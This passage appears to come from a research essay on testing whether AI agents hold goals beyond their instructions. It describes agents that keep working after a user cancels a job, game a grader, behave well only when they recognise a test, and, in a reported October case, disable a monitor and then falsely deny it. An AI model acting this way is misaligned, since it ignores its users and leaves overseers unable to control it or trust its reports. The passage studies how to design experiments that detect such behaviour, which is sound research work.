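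The test is harder to interpret if agents copy their own past behaviour, as Arike and colleagues suspect. Even after the user has cancelled the job, such an agent may keep trying to get past an obstacle because its record already contains ten attempts. The experimenter should therefore also repeat the cancelled run with the earlier attempts removed from the record. An agent that stops only in this second run was probably copying its earlier attempts.

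An agent may also be aiming for a high grade from whatever evaluates its work. In training, finishing the task usually earns a high grade, so the experimenter has to separate the two goals, for example by telling the agent that the grader will reward an honest report of failure. An agent aiming for a high grade will then stop and report, whereas one aiming to finish the task will still be inclined to get past the obstacle.

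An agent that recognises that it is being tested can undermine all these comparisons by behaving well throughout. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that success in behavioural tests becomes a weaker sign of alignment as systems grow more capable, since a system with misaligned goals may find it useful to appear helpful. Researchers therefore have reason to examine the model's internal activity as well. Bad results are also more informative than good ones, because an agent has little reason to fake bad behaviour such as disabling monitors.

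An agent that is only persisting on its given task can still be harmful, since a person who intervenes can be an obstacle to that task. But the remedy would be different. If the agent stops when the user cancels the job, people can control it through its instructions, and the main work is to make those instructions clear and train it to respect limits. If it continues after the cancellation, and habit has been ruled out, it still has the goal without the instruction, as the power-seeking argument requires.

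The false denial in October needs its own test, because the coding work was already done when the user asked about the monitor. The agent may have lied to get the work accepted or to keep the monitor off, or it may have misreported its actions by mistake. An experimenter could ask the same question after telling the agent that the user has accepted the work, and again after the user has restored the monitor. If the denials stop in the first case, the agent was probably lying to get the work accepted, and if they stop only in the second, it was probably lying to keep the monitor off. If they continue in both, and a fresh copy of the model makes the same mistake when it reads the record, a reporting error becomes the more likely explanation.
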